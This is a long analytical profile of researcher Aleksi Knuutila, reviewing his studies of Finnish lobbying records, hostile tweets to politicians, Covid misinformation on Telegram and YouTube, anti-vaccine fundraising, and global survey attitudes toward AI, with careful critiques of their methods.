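# Aleksi Knuutila: career, research and public statements on AI

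## Who is Aleksi Knuutila, and what did he do before Oxford?

Aleksi Knuutila is a Finnish anthropologist and data scientist who studies political communities and how they communicate online. He was a postdoctoral researcher on the Computational Propaganda Project at the Oxford Internet Institute, and he now leads a project on reliable AI at the University of Helsinki. Before Oxford, he worked mostly on Finnish questions: who can see government records, who lobbies parliament, and who sends abuse to politicians.

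A few terms recur in his later work. Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and large data sets to manipulate public opinion, mostly on social media. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Deliberately deceptive misinformation is usually called disinformation. Generative AI means models trained on existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or video.

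The dates of his career are patchy:

- **PhD, University College London:** his biographies give no year, but he had the degree by 2018.
- **Researcher, Open Knowledge Finland:** active in 2017; his biographies give neither a start nor an end date.
- **Writer and developer, London:** 2018, again without a start or an end.
- **Hate-speech study for the Finnish government:** the report came out in October 2019.
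- **Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford:** in post by 2021; his Oxford biographies do not date the appointment.
- **Project leader, University of Helsinki:** his present post.

### Anthropology and computation

Knuutila took his doctorate in the digital anthropology programme at University College London. According to *Dr Aleksi Knuutila*, his Oxford Internet Institute staff biography, he did long fieldwork for his thesis with a contemporary monastic community in inner-city Austin, Texas. He studied how its communal practice connected with its political imaginary (roughly, the picture its members shared of how society is and could be ordered). The biography does not give the thesis's title, year or findings.

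He used ethnography there. An ethnographer spends months or years with a group, joins in its daily life, talks with its members and records what they do and how they explain it. This can show what an action means to the people who perform it, which is hard to learn from counting actions. But the method covers few people and relies heavily on one observer's judgement.

Knuutila says he is interested in combining this sort of interpretation with the computational study of large digital data sets. His profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists online ethnography alongside machine learning and natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer. In his hate-speech study (below), for example, an algorithm sorted Twitter accounts into clusters according to who followed whom, and the researchers then had to read the accounts to decide what the clusters were.

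### Personal data and freedom of information

Knuutila worked as a researcher at Open Knowledge Finland, an association that campaigns for open data and open government. At the end of 2017, it had 472 members and five employees, four of them part-time, according to its *Annual Report 2017*.

His advice to the government was about an idea called MyData. He was the fifth author of the updated edition of *MyData*, a primer by Poikola, Kuikkaniemi and colleagues, which the Ministry of Transport and Communications published in 2018. The primer says personal data count as MyData only if the person they describe has both the right and the practical means to obtain them, use them freely and pass them on. In the model it favours, an "operator" manages the person's permissions. For example, someone who wants a recruitment site to see their study record in a national register gives consent through the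 operator, and the register then sends the record directly to the site. The primer acknowledges that a clumsy version could take people more time and trouble than they spend on their data now.

A year earlier, in *MyData muutosvoimana*, Knuutila, Kokkonen and colleagues (2017) had worked out what this would mean for public registers. The government had asked how MyData would affect its agencies' work, computer systems and funding. The team interviewed people who keep the registers and people who use them, and held two workshops. The problem they describe is that the law fixes the permitted uses of a register in advance and changes slowly, and that anyone who wants data from several authorities has to arrange permission with each one.

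They set out five levels of MyData for agencies to choose from, rather than a single compulsory system. They also proposed template terms and a common, readable way of telling people how a service uses their data. They examined the likely effects in three case studies, on the population register, health care and transport. They wrote that sharing data could make new services cheaper to develop, but these savings remain a forecast. In the foreword, a Ministry of Finance official wrote that the government would draw on the findings in preparing its MyData policy.

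Knuutila also administers tietopyynto.fi, a digital archive of freedom-of-information requests. Anyone can use the site to send a Finnish authority such a request, which relies on a legal right to see documents that public bodies hold. According to an undated Open Knowledge Foundation biography, *Aleksi Knuutila*, he was developing a toolkit for using these requests to get information about the data and analytics that public bodies use. His later Oxford biographies do not mention the toolkit.

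By 2018 he was living in London. The Tutki 2018 conference described him as a writer and developer who maintained tietopyynto.fi and built infrastructure for company-ownership data with OpenOwnership. His topic there was the lobbying project, which had attracted a lot of attention in Finland the year before.

### The parliament's visitor log

In 2017 Finland had almost no regulation of lobbying, but it did have a security log of everyone who entered the parliament building. Knuutila and Georgia Panagiotidou, a software developer and designer who worked on the project with him, describe in an undated blog post how the log became public. In 2014 parliament dropped a citizens' initiative on copyright. Activists from the organisation Open Ministry and journalists from the broadcaster Svenska Yle asked for the log to find out who had met the members influential in the case. Parliament refused,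 and after more than two years of litigation the supreme administrative court ruled in December 2016 that the log was public.

Parliament then began deleting the newest entries every day. The ruling still obliged it to keep an archive of older entries, but it would show these only on paper, in its own offices. Parliament's own minutes, published under its Finnish name, also reflect the deletion (Eduskunta, 2017). In them, its office commission declined to revise a decision about visitor data, saying the data no longer existed. The commission also accepted that the security department's daily entries are public documents.

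In the summer of 2017, a team of three went to the parliament's offices four times, took the staples out of the printouts and photographed a full year of visit records in close to 2,000 images. They used open-source software to turn the photographs into text and the text into tables. The team corrected some of the software's mistakes and linked each entry to its photograph so that others could check it. This took about a month of full-time work.

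The log mostly held names and dates, so it showed nothing about lobbying until the team researched the names. They matched names against the parliament's website to identify members and party staff, then looked up the 500 most frequent visitors in public sources to see whom they worked for. The affiliations are therefore the team's own research, and they cover the regular visitors, not everyone behind the roughly 25,000 visits.

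The team's analysis found that representatives of private industry were more likely to have access to the governing parties, while trade unions and non-governmental organisations met more often with the opposition. A cynic, Knuutila and Panagiotidou admit, would say everyone knew this already. Their reply is that documentation makes it harder to ignore. (A log of visits can show access. It cannot show that a visitor changed anyone's mind.)

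They gave the data first to selected journalists, under embargo, and later to any journalist who asked. They never released it to the general public, because the log contained personal details. At least 50 articles followed. Some were serious investigations of lobbying, for example by Uber and a Russian-backed payday lender, but many outlets just listed the most frequent names. Four of the eight parties in parliament promised to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and parliament started to release daily electronic snapshots of the log.

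Knuutila and Panagiotidou call these significant victories. Open Knowledge Finland was more guarded. Its director wrote in the annual report that the association was still waiting for political action. Parliament later passed an act, whose text is in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus*, that requires lobbyists to report their activities to a public register. They report twice a year and give financial details once a year, according to Avoindata.suomi.fi's *Data kept in the Finnish Transparency Register*. The campaign had argued for rules of this kind, but this does not show that it brought them about.

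His Oxford biography credits Knuutila with using freedom of information to open up the first data sets on meetings between lobbyists and Finnish members of parliament. That is fair but incomplete, since other people had fought and won the court case, and his team did the slow work afterwards. The blog post says this took several months of labour, which it suggests no newsroom could have afforded. It also argues that transparency campaigners had been too polite, and that an institution's reaction to an uninvited disclosure can be as revealing as the documents. Parliament's decision to delete its log is a good example, since it guaranteed press interest in the older records.

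### Hostile messages to politicians

The study that led most directly towards Oxford was commissioned by the Finnish Prime Minister's Office, which his Oxford biography calls the Cabinet Office. *Viha vallassa* (2019, officially titled "The impact of hate speech on public decision-making" in English) combined a survey, 14 interviews and a large collection of Twitter messages. Knuutila wrote it with Heidi Kosonen, Tuija Saresma, Paula Haara and Reeta Pöyhtäri.

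In the survey, 34% of 1,307 municipal decision-makers said they had experienced hate speech or harassment because of their public duties. Among members of parliament and their assistants, the figure was 45%, though only 86 answered. Of the municipal decision-makers who had been targeted, 28% said they had become less willing to take part in decision-making. Knuutila told the newspaper Kansan Uutiset that hate speech can be impulsive, but people also use it deliberately as political pressure to silence a person or a view.

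The team studied the messages themselves partly because surveys depend on what each respondent regards as hate speech. Between 16 March and 1 August 2019, a period that included a national and a European election, they collected about 375,000 public tweets directed at 1,260 accounts of candidates and sitting politicians. They stored each tweet as soon as it appeared, before anyone could delete it.

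They did not try to detect hate speech as such. Many definitions of it turn on the speaker's motives, which a program can hardly judge, and openly racist or sexist language was fairly rare in these public messages. They looked for "hostile speech" instead, a broader category of language that aims to demean or threaten a person or group. The detection had two steps:

1. A filter kept only messages with at least one of 221 "alert words", mainly swear words and slurs. Finnish words take many endings and join into long compounds, so software first reduced every word to its basic parts.
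2. A classifier then judged whether the message was in fact hostile, since most messages with such words are not. The team labelled 2,350 messages by hand and used them to train a small convolutional neural network, a type of model that can pick up some patterns in word order. Its input was a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, which researchers at the University of Turku had derived from a Finnish discussion forum.

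The authors call the classifier's results moderate. It was right about 71% of the time (accuracy 0.709), with a precision of 0.731, a recall of 0.709 and an F1 score of 0.714. Precision is normally the share of flagged messages that are hostile, recall is the share of hostile messages that the model flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average.

These numbers are a little odd, because recall equals accuracy to three decimals and the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall is 0.720, not 0.714. Both happen when software averages the scores for hostile and harmless messages. If that is the explanation, the report never gives the error rate among the flagged messages, which is the figure a reader most needs. Its technical appendix also omits how often the human labellers agreed and what share of their sample was hostile.

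By this method, slightly under 2% of the messages were hostile, about 50 a day. Knuutila and colleagues think the true number is higher, because the filter misses veiled threats in everyday words. But false alarms inflate the count, and a classifier this rough may have produced many, so the 2% is best read as an order of magnitude. They allowed for this imprecision when reporting on individual politicians, publishing only whether each had passed a threshold of 20 or 100 hostile messages.

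Twelve members of parliament received just over half of all the hostile messages sent to members. Hostility peaked after media events, such as a new member's account of sexism in parliament, and was not unusually high in the week before the national election. More men than women passed the threshold of 20 (41 against 19), whereas in the survey women had reported more hate speech than men. Men tweeted about a quarter more than women, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The conflicting results are also a reason not to rely on either method alone.

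On the senders' side, some 2,200 accounts sent about 5,500 hostile messages, most of them only one or two. Just 204 accounts sent half. To see who the persistent senders were, the team took the 286 accounts with at least five hostile messages, removed those that were closed or followed none of the others, and mapped who followed whom among the remaining 227. Two clusters stood out, with few or no links between them:

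| Group | Accounts | How the authors read it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cluster | 160 | Conservative or anti-immigration |
| Smaller cluster | 53 | Mostly liberal or left-wing |
| Linked to both | 14 | No separate description |

The larger cluster sent about 75% of this network's hostile messages. It also contained nearly all the anonymous accounts, which had few followers (a median of 239) but had each posted more than 10,000 messages on average, mostly in other people's conversations. Even so, most of the hostility seemed to come from people who used their own names.

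His Oxford biography describes this as work on the structures of political groups that spread hate speech. "Groups" suggests more organisation than the data show. The clusters are sets of accounts that follow one another, and the messages are hostile speech in the broader sense. The researchers say they could not tell whether anyone had organised the activity. They guess that no one needed to, because users see whom others are attacking and join in.

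The team continued to use the material in *Poliittisten toimijoiden kokema vihapuhe sukupuolittuneena poliittisena väkivaltana* (Saresma, Pöyhtäri and colleagues, 2020), which treated hate speech against politicians as gendered political violence and had Knuutila as fifth author. All five authors also presented the results to parliament in a statement on the government's foreign and security policy report. That statement, *Lausunto ulko- ja turvallisuuspoliittiseen selontekoon ”Viha vallassa” -tutkimuksen tulosten pohjalta* (Knuutila, Pöyhtäri and colleagues, 2021), lists his affiliation as Oxford University.

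## What did he find about misinformation at Oxford?

At Oxford, Knuutila studied how misleading material finds an audience: which platforms carry it, who passes it on and, in one paper, how the people behind it raise money. On Telegram, a messaging app, he and his colleagues found it in a fairly small number of busy channels. Misleading Covid videos on YouTube seemed to get many of their views through Facebook, which is the more interesting result and also the less secure one. (He also wrote two studies of public fears using the World Risk Poll, a global survey.)

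### The Computational Propaganda Project

Philip Howard, a sociologist and professor of Internet Studies, directed the project. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Philip Howard*, his group has studied automated accounts, or bots, and other ways of manipulating opinion since 2012. The group started with fieldwork among the consultants and programmers whom political clients hire to make bots. During the pandemic it also studied false claims about Covid and how platforms responded to them. The group published many of its results as "data memos", which are a few pages long and are not peer reviewed. Knuutila led two of these in 2020.

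The Oxford Internet Institute connects him with two research programmes. One was the Oxford Martin Programme on Misinformation, Science and Media, which studied how misinformation campaigns, news coverage and social media affect people's understanding of science. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Misinformation, Science and Media* dates it to 2018–2023, while the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford Martin Programme on Misinformation, Science and Media* has it starting in August 2017. The other studied divisive online news in Britain in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Polish. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Alternative News Networks* dates it from December 2019 to September 2021.

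Knuutila's own dates at Oxford are less clear. His earliest dated publication there came out on 20 July 2020, and a May 2022 article still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher at the institute. A December 2022 article also gives Oxford as his affiliation, but it was first submitted in October 2021, so it is weak evidence that he was still there.

Howard, Aliaksandr Herasimenka and Jonathan Bright co-wrote all five of the Oxford papers below. Herasimenka, a political communication researcher, led the two later papers. He became the programme's director of research and now lectures in data science and communication, according to the University of Liverpool's *Dr Aliaksandr Herasimenka*. Bright, a political scientist on the institute's faculty, left in 2022 to head work on AI for public services at the Alan Turing Institute, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

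Hubert Au, a doctoral student and research assistant, joined them for the work on YouTube. *A Dataset of COVID-Related Misinformation Videos and their Spread on Social Media* (Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues, 2021), which came from that work, credits Knuutila with the conception, analysis and writing. Herasimenka and Au also did analysis, and Bright and Howard administered the project and helped with the writing.

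### News and junk news on Telegram

Telegram has private chats and also public channels where an owner broadcasts to subscribers. During the period the team studied, Telegram had no algorithm that recommended posts, and it moderated political content lightly. Several far-right figures moved there after Facebook and YouTube banned them.

Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues based their July 2020 memo, *Junk News Distribution on Telegram*, on an open data set that other researchers had built. Telegram has no directory of channels, so those researchers started with 250 English-language channels and found more by following forwarded messages, until they had about 28,000. Knuutila's team extracted 7.7 million messages that contained links and were sent between October 2018 and September 2019. They then looked for English-language news sources whose links had received at least 2 million views.

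Of the twelve sources that passed, four were what the project calls junk news, meaning outlets that imitate journalism but publish misleading or extremely partisan material. These four received a third of the views. The New York Times came first, with 17.3 million views from about 61,000 messages. TR News, a site associated with the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson, came second, with 8.4 million views from about 2,100 messages.

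But the junk sites relied almost entirely on their own channels, whereas many unconnected channels posted links to the Guardian or the BBC. Knuutila and colleagues concluded that junk news had a loyal audience on Telegram and few ways to expand it.

They also describe this audience as more engaged. A typical post on Robinson's channel had views equal to 33% of its subscribers, compared with 3% for the New York Times. However, the median for all channels in the data set was 36%, so Robinson's followers were about as attentive as Telegram users in general. The Times's figure was unusually low, perhaps because its channel posted more than 30,000 messages in the year, compared with 935 on Robinson's.

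Two years later the team analysed the same data again with a stricter design. *Misinformation and professional news on largely unmoderated platforms* (Herasimenka, Bright and colleagues, 2022) compared links to 94 known misleading sites with links to 14 news organisations that Americans trust. The team had four hypotheses: that misleading posts would get more views, that users would share them more, that channels with many of them would be more active, and that misleading posts would appear in fewer channels.

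| | Professional news | Misleading sources |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 126,515 | 76,056 |
| Channels with such posts | 1,258 | 435 |
| Average number of such posts per channel | 101 | 175 |

The data supported the last three. The odds that someone shared a post were about four times higher if it linked to a misleading source. Channels with misleading links had about 18% more views per subscriber, after adjusting for how much they posted. Professional news appeared in almost three times as many channels as misleading links did.

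Misleading posts received 14% fewer views, contradicting the first hypothesis. Herasimenka and colleagues take this as a sign that good journalism can outcompete misleading content even where moderation is minimal.

The 14% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for channel size and the number of shares, so it compares posts in similar channels. It does not show which kind of source had more views in total.

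The article's main conclusion is that misinformation on Telegram has a small and active audience. The number of channels was small, but a few channels can have many subscribers, and the article does not compare subscriber numbers for the two kinds of source. The two Telegram papers also differ on virality. The memo found none, while the article describes misleading content as spreading virally even without an algorithm. Users never shared most of the posts in the article's data, which fits the memo's description better.

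### Covid videos on YouTube

In September 2020 the team turned to a platform that did moderate. YouTube had promised to remove medically unfounded videos about Covid, but it published only totals, so outsiders could not tell which videos it had removed or how many people had seen them first. Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-Related Misinformation on YouTube*, reconstructed part of this from traces on other sites:

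1. They cut an existing list of 268 Covid-related keywords to 71, and searched for matching posts on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter that linked to YouTube. The search covered October 2019 to June 2020, except on Twitter, where the data ended in April.
2. This gave them 1,091,876 distinct videos. They followed every link and, if the video had gone, recorded the reason on the page. YouTube had removed 8,105 of them, or 0.74%, for breaking its Community Guidelines.
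3. Facebook posts still displayed the titles of the missing videos and the start of their descriptions. Facebook also supplied total shares, comments and reactions, including those on private profiles.
4. The Wayback Machine, a service that saves copies of web pages, had old copies of 935 of the video pages, which showed the view counts. For 420 videos the team could also estimate the time online, from the upload date to the first saved copy with a removal notice.

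The team counted all 8,105 videos as misinformation. This spared them from judging medical claims themselves, but YouTube's guidelines also prohibit content such as nudity and harassment, and YouTube was relying more than usual on automated detection at the time. Knuutila and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines cover more than misinformation, but assume that false content was the main reason for removal. That is plausible for videos about Covid, but they did not check a sample. The method also misses every false video that YouTube left up.

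The videos stayed online for an average of 41 days, though this figure is rough. The Wayback Machine may have saved the removal notice long after the removal, which would make the average too high, but videos that YouTube removed after July 2020 are missing, which would make it too low. YouTube's own figures are much better. It removed over 6 million videos of all kinds in the first three months of 2020, three quarters of them before they had ten views. The two results are compatible because a video that almost nobody has seen is unlikely to appear on Facebook.

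The average video had 149,825 views before its removal. The archive tends to save pages that people share widely, so the average for all 8,105 was probably lower. Three videos, including the conspiracy documentary *Plandemic*, received 40% of all shares, comments and reactions. The team found 89 uploaded copies of *Plandemic*.

Users shared the videos almost 20 million times. The YouTube videos of five large news broadcasters, including CNN and the BBC, had 15 million shares in the same period. The comparison is slightly unfair to the broadcasters, because they also reach social media through their own websites.

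### Did Facebook bring the viewers?

The memo's central claim is that these videos reached their audience mostly through Facebook. The average video had 2,427 shares on Facebook and only 63 posts and retweets on Twitter. YouTube views had a correlation of 0.70 with Facebook shares but just 0.12 with the channel's number of subscribers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. There were about 15 views for each Facebook share.

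A correlation cannot show that the shares caused the views. People who find a video on YouTube may then share it on Facebook, and an alarming video may spread on both sites because it is alarming. YouTube's search and recommendations could also have brought in views despite the weak link with subscriber numbers, since they reach people who don't subscribe to any channels.

The sample also excluded videos that spread only within YouTube, because the team found videos by searching social media. Some of Facebook's apparent importance therefore comes from the search method. Determining Facebook's actual role would require YouTube's own records of where viewers came from, which the team did not have.

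Facebook's defences did little in any case. Its outside fact-checkers could attach a warning label to a false link, which also reduced the post's visibility, but only 55 of the 8,105 videos had one. (Posts that Facebook had already deleted would not show up in this count.)

The team also found that 32,607 public Facebook pages and groups had posted the videos, and that 250 of them generated as many shares as all the others together. Of these 250, the 91 that operated mainly in English included 27 devoted to conspiracy theories, 25 political communities and 18 run by or for commentators and news networks, with smaller numbers devoted to religion, alternative medicine, music and sport.

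Knuutila and colleagues argue that banning the 250 would have a limited effect, because public pages and groups accounted for less than 5% of the videos' engagement on Facebook. The rest came from elsewhere on the site, probably from millions of people posting on their own profiles. They therefore reject the idea that misinformation is a problem caused by particular communities or malicious actors. The argument is good, although many of those people may have first seen the videos on public pages.

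YouTube had tried to make doubtful videos less visible in its search results and recommendations. Knuutila and his co-authors argue that this cannot work alone if people arrive by a link from another site. Their point holds even if Facebook brought fewer viewers than the memo suggests, because a link still works when YouTube ranks the video lower. Deleting a video breaks every link to it, but many of these videos stayed up for weeks first, and users could upload them again.

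### The data set and its later use

The team published the material and its code for others to use as *A dataset of Covid-related misinformation videos and their spread on social media* (2021). The accompanying peer-reviewed paper appeared in the Journal of Open Humanities Data in June 2021. It covers 8,122 videos, 17 more than the memo, and gives no reason for the difference. The data include the old links, channel and post identifiers, Facebook engagement and, where the team could recover them, titles, view counts and dates. Researchers can use these to look for surviving copies of videos that would otherwise be hard to find.

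The paper is less careful than the memo about why YouTube removed the videos. Knuutila and colleagues write that YouTube removed them because they contained false information, and leave out the memo's caution that there could be other reasons. That caution still matters for anyone who reuses the data.

At least one later study relied on the 41-day figure. In *YouTube COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo examined tweets from 2021 and waited at least two months before checking whether linked videos were still up, to give YouTube time to remove them. On a median day, about 11% of the YouTube links in the vaccine-related tweets led to videos that were no longer available. They found that anti-vaccine messages predominated in the other posts of people who had shared such videos.

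*Content and Engagement Trends in COVID-19 YouTube Videos* (2025) summarises work by Gruzd and colleagues, who studied in more detail what happens when a Facebook user follows a link to a vaccine video and YouTube then recommends similar ones. People still came across misinformation, despite both companies' efforts. This suggests that Facebook and YouTube's own recommendations can together lead people to misinformation, which the memo's contrast between them rather obscures.

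The platforms have since loosened their rules. YouTube retired its remaining separate Covid rules in December 2024. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would replace outside fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, the database the team used to search Facebook and Reddit, in August 2024. A researcher repeating the study now would need another source of posts, and could no longer treat a removal as a likely sign of false claims about Covid.

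### How anti-vaccination groups raise money

The last of the five papers, *The political economy of digital profiteering*, moves from the audience for misinformation to its producers. Knuutila was the fifth of seven authors, and the second, Yung Au, is not the Hubert Au of the YouTube study. Between November 2020 and May 2021, Herasimenka, Au and colleagues examined 59 English-language groups and individuals whose websites published almost exclusively anti-vaccination material. Researchers working in pairs recorded whether each site asked for donations, sold things, carried advertisements or charged for membership.

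They found a way of raising money, or a network of linked sites, in 51 of the 59 cases. Donations were the most common method (34 sites), followed by books, films and other information products (24), merchandise such as health supplements (18), advertising (13) and membership fees (10). Most of the sites that asked for donations took them through PayPal. Some had charitable status, which let them use services such as Amazon's donation scheme.

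The team also searched the sites' code for Google identification numbers, which website owners use to track visitors or sell advertising. If two sites have the same number, the same people may run both. The team used these numbers to connect one anti-vaccination site to a cluster of 20 domains, several of which sold supplements. Sites run by different people can also share a number, though, because a web designer may copy code from one client's site to another.

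Herasimenka and colleagues argue that these groups mix the methods of radical movements, online celebrities and junk news sites. They could not estimate how much money each method brought in, so "profiteering" is a strong word for the paper's title. Physicians for Informed Consent, one group with public accounts, reported an income of $165,188 in 2019 from donations, grants and membership dues, which would support a small campaign but does not show that anyone got rich.

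The press release, *New research uncovers how misinformation groups make money online* (Herasimenka, 2023), went a little further than the evidence. Herasimenka wrote that 85% of the websites showed some attempt to make a profit, although many were only asking for donations. He also called for payment companies and other businesses to stop serving groups that spread health misinformation. The study showed that many of these groups depended on a few mainstream companies, above all PayPal, but it did not test whether losing those services would stop the groups or just send them to other providers.

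## What did his surveys show about public fear of AI and of misinformation?

At Oxford, Knuutila and two colleagues analysed the 2019 World Risk Poll; he did not run any surveys himself. In the poll, about 40% of people expected AI to mostly help their country and 30% expected it to mostly do harm. Among regular internet users, 58.5% worried about receiving false information. Both results predate ChatGPT, and neither supports all the policy advice he and his co-authors drew from it.

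### The World Risk Poll

Gallup, a polling company, conducted the poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people aged 15 and over in 142 countries, nearly all of them between May 2019 and January 2020. The Oxford authors had no part in designing the questions or collecting the answers.

In countries where most people have a telephone, Gallup mainly dialled random numbers. Elsewhere, interviewers walked from a set starting point, tried every third home and spoke to one randomly chosen member of the household. The Oxford papers say that every country had at least 1,000 interviews. That is nearly right, but Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) lists 501 for Jamaica in its account of the methods, and more than 3,000 each for China and India.

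Gallup weighted the answers so that each national sample matched the population by gender, age and, where it had reliable figures, education or social status. The Oxford team then weighted countries by population when it calculated regional averages, so India dominates the South Asian average and China dominates the East Asian one.

For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error around a proportion P is:

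MOE = 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n)

With 1,000 people and P at 0.5, this gives 3.1 percentage points, the number in the Oxford papers. But weighting and interviewing several households in the same neighbourhood both make a sample less precise. The Foundation's margins account only for weighting, and most are between 3.2 and 4.3 points.

The response rates are a bigger problem, with a median of 80% in Central and Western Africa but only 6% in North America and 7% in Northern and Western Europe. People who agreed to an interview may think differently from those who refused, and the margin of error doesn't account for this. A gap of a few points between North America and another region is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

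### What people expected from AI

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) launched in July 2020 to advise governments on using AI in public administration. That October it published a paper on the poll, *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020). Lisa-Maria Neudert, the lead author, was the Commission's secretary, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute and a researcher in the group Howard directed.

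Gallup had asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. It asked the same about genetically modified food and nuclear power. These are the regional answers on AI, as Neudert and colleagues calculated them:

| Region | Mostly harm (%) | Mostly help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 26 |
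| North America | 47 | 41 |
| Europe | 43 | 38 |
| Central Asia | 34 | 36 |
| Middle East | 33 | 38 |
| South Asia | 33 | 31 |
| Africa | 31 | 41 |
| Southeast Asia | 25 | 37 |
| East Asia | 11 | 59 |

In China only 9% expected harm, while in Belgium more than half did. Differences this large are hard to put down to sampling.

The rest of the answers are harder to interpret. The Oxford paper reports that between 12% and 21% of people in each region said "neither", and it has no column for people without an opinion. But Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists "don't have an opinion" as a possible answer. When Gallup repeated the question in 2021, 22% had no opinion and only 2% said "neither", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). Most people in the Oxford paper's "neither" column therefore probably had no opinion about AI.

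Views of AI varied less by occupation than by region. Executives in business and government were the most hopeful, with 47% expecting AI to help and 36% expecting harm, followed by professionals and office workers. Construction and manufacturing workers were more likely to expect harm (42%) than help (35%), as were service workers (41% and 35%). Neudert and colleagues note that manufacturing and services have a long history of automation.

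That may be part of the reason, but the paper pools workers from around the world. Farmers and fishers were the group least likely to expect harm (28%), and many of the world's farmers live in Asia. An occupation can look hopeful simply because of where its members live. Comparing occupations within each country would have controlled for this.

The paper's conclusion is also wrong about South Asia. It states that people in South and East Asia are much more likely to see AI as beneficial. This is true of East Asia, but the table shows South Asians almost evenly split, with slightly more expecting harm. They were also less likely than North Americans to expect benefits (31% against 41%).

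### Can one question guide governments?

Neudert and colleagues concluded that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince voters that machine learning was worth the investment. They said governments should design, buy and run the systems responsibly, and persuade citizens that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The first task is sensible whatever the public thinks. The prediction about voters doesn't follow from the data, because the question mentioned neither government nor public services. Someone might expect robots to destroy jobs and still welcome software that speeds up a tax refund, or look forward to better medicine but object to an algorithm that decides who gets welfare benefits. Even on the broad question, more people worldwide expected help than harm.

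The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), reported that almost half of North Americans worried about the use of AI "in public life", although Gallup had not asked them about this.

In the 2021 poll, people were more positive about AI in general than about one particular use. Worldwide, 39% said AI would mostly help, but only 27% said they would feel safe in a self-driving car, and that share was no higher than 45% in any country. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed mostly American and European research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and also found that support varies widely with the application. They warn that results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

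The regional pattern also shifted between 2019 and 2021, although the global result hardly moved and East Asia remained the most hopeful region. The Oxford paper had found more hope than fear in Africa, but in 2021 all four of the poll's African regions leaned towards expecting harm. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected harm and 22% expected help. Europe moved in the opposite direction, with more people expecting help than harm in Northern/Western, Southern and Eastern Europe.

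Opinion may have changed, but so had the way Gallup asked the question. In 2021 the question followed one about driverless cars, and interviewers told anyone who asked for a definition that they could say they had no opinion. About a third of Americans chose neither help nor harm that year, compared with 12% of North Americans in the 2019 data. Lloyd's Register Foundation cautions that people may understand "AI" in very different ways.

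Neudert and colleagues left the causes of the differences between countries to later research, but there are some clues in the 2021 data. Among people with internet access, 44% expected AI to help, compared with 28% of those without it. People who said religion was unimportant in their daily lives were also more hopeful than those who said it was important (48% against 32%), and this gap remained among people with internet access and a higher education. These associations do not show that going online makes anyone more hopeful.

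Lloyd's Register Foundation still runs the poll, and its *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* (2026) accompanies reports on the 2025 interviews. But the Foundation's published question lists for 2023 and 2025 do not include the AI question, so the poll has no answers to that question from after the release of ChatGPT.

### Who worries about false information?

The same poll asked people who had used the internet in the past 30 days whether they worried about fraud, online bullying and receiving false information. *Global Fears of Disinformation*, a short paper by Knuutila, Neudert and Howard (December 2020), found that false information was the most common of the three worries. But it also reports that when Gallup asked people to name the greatest risk to their safety in their own words, only about 2% mentioned technology, while 18% named violence and 15% traffic accidents.

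Knuutila, Neudert and Howard published the fuller, peer-reviewed analysis, *Who is afraid of fake news?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in April 2022. They found that 58.5% of 89,613 internet users worried about false information, compared with 53% in the earlier paper. The article does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the two calculations weighted countries differently, which would matter because worry was below average in both India and China.

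Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest regional figure, at 74.2%. South Asia had the lowest, given as 31.2% in the article's abstract and 32.2% in its table. Individual countries varied more widely, from 87.4% in Malawi to 26.4% in Lithuania.

To find out what went with worry, the authors fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person worries, and each x is 1 if a description fits that person (for example, being aged 15 to 29) and 0 otherwise. Each b is the effect of one description when the others stay the same. Raising e to the power of b gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that description multiplies the odds of worrying.

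Personal characteristics had small effects. Younger people worried more than older people (61.1% of those aged 15 to 29, against 53.8% of those over 64), and women slightly more than men. People on low incomes worried more than people on high incomes (68.3% against 57.9%). The article also reports that worry rises with education, but this appears only in the model. In the raw figures, the three education groups are within 1.3 points of one another.

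The model also included features of each country, including its political system. For this it used a standard classification from the Varieties of Democracy project, which separates liberal democracies, with multiparty elections and the rule of law, from electoral democracies and two kinds of autocracy. According to the article, people in liberal democracies were 24% more likely to worry, and people in closed autocracies were 30% less likely.

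These percentages appear to be changes in odds, so the changes in the share of people who worry are smaller. In a group where 58.5% of people worry, the odds are 0.585/0.415, or about 1.41. Increasing those odds by 24% gives 1.75, which means that about 64% worry, while reducing them by 30% means that about 50% do.

The link with democracy is also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Everyone in a country has the same political system, so for this question the data contain 142 cases rather than 89,613. The article mentions no adjustment for this, and without one the confidence intervals would be too narrow. The model as a whole explains little. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits the answers than a model with no characteristics in it, is 0.03, where 0 means no better. Knuutila and his co-authors acknowledge the weak fit and say they cannot fully explain the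 link. They suggest that misinformation had been an unusually prominent topic in European and North American debate.

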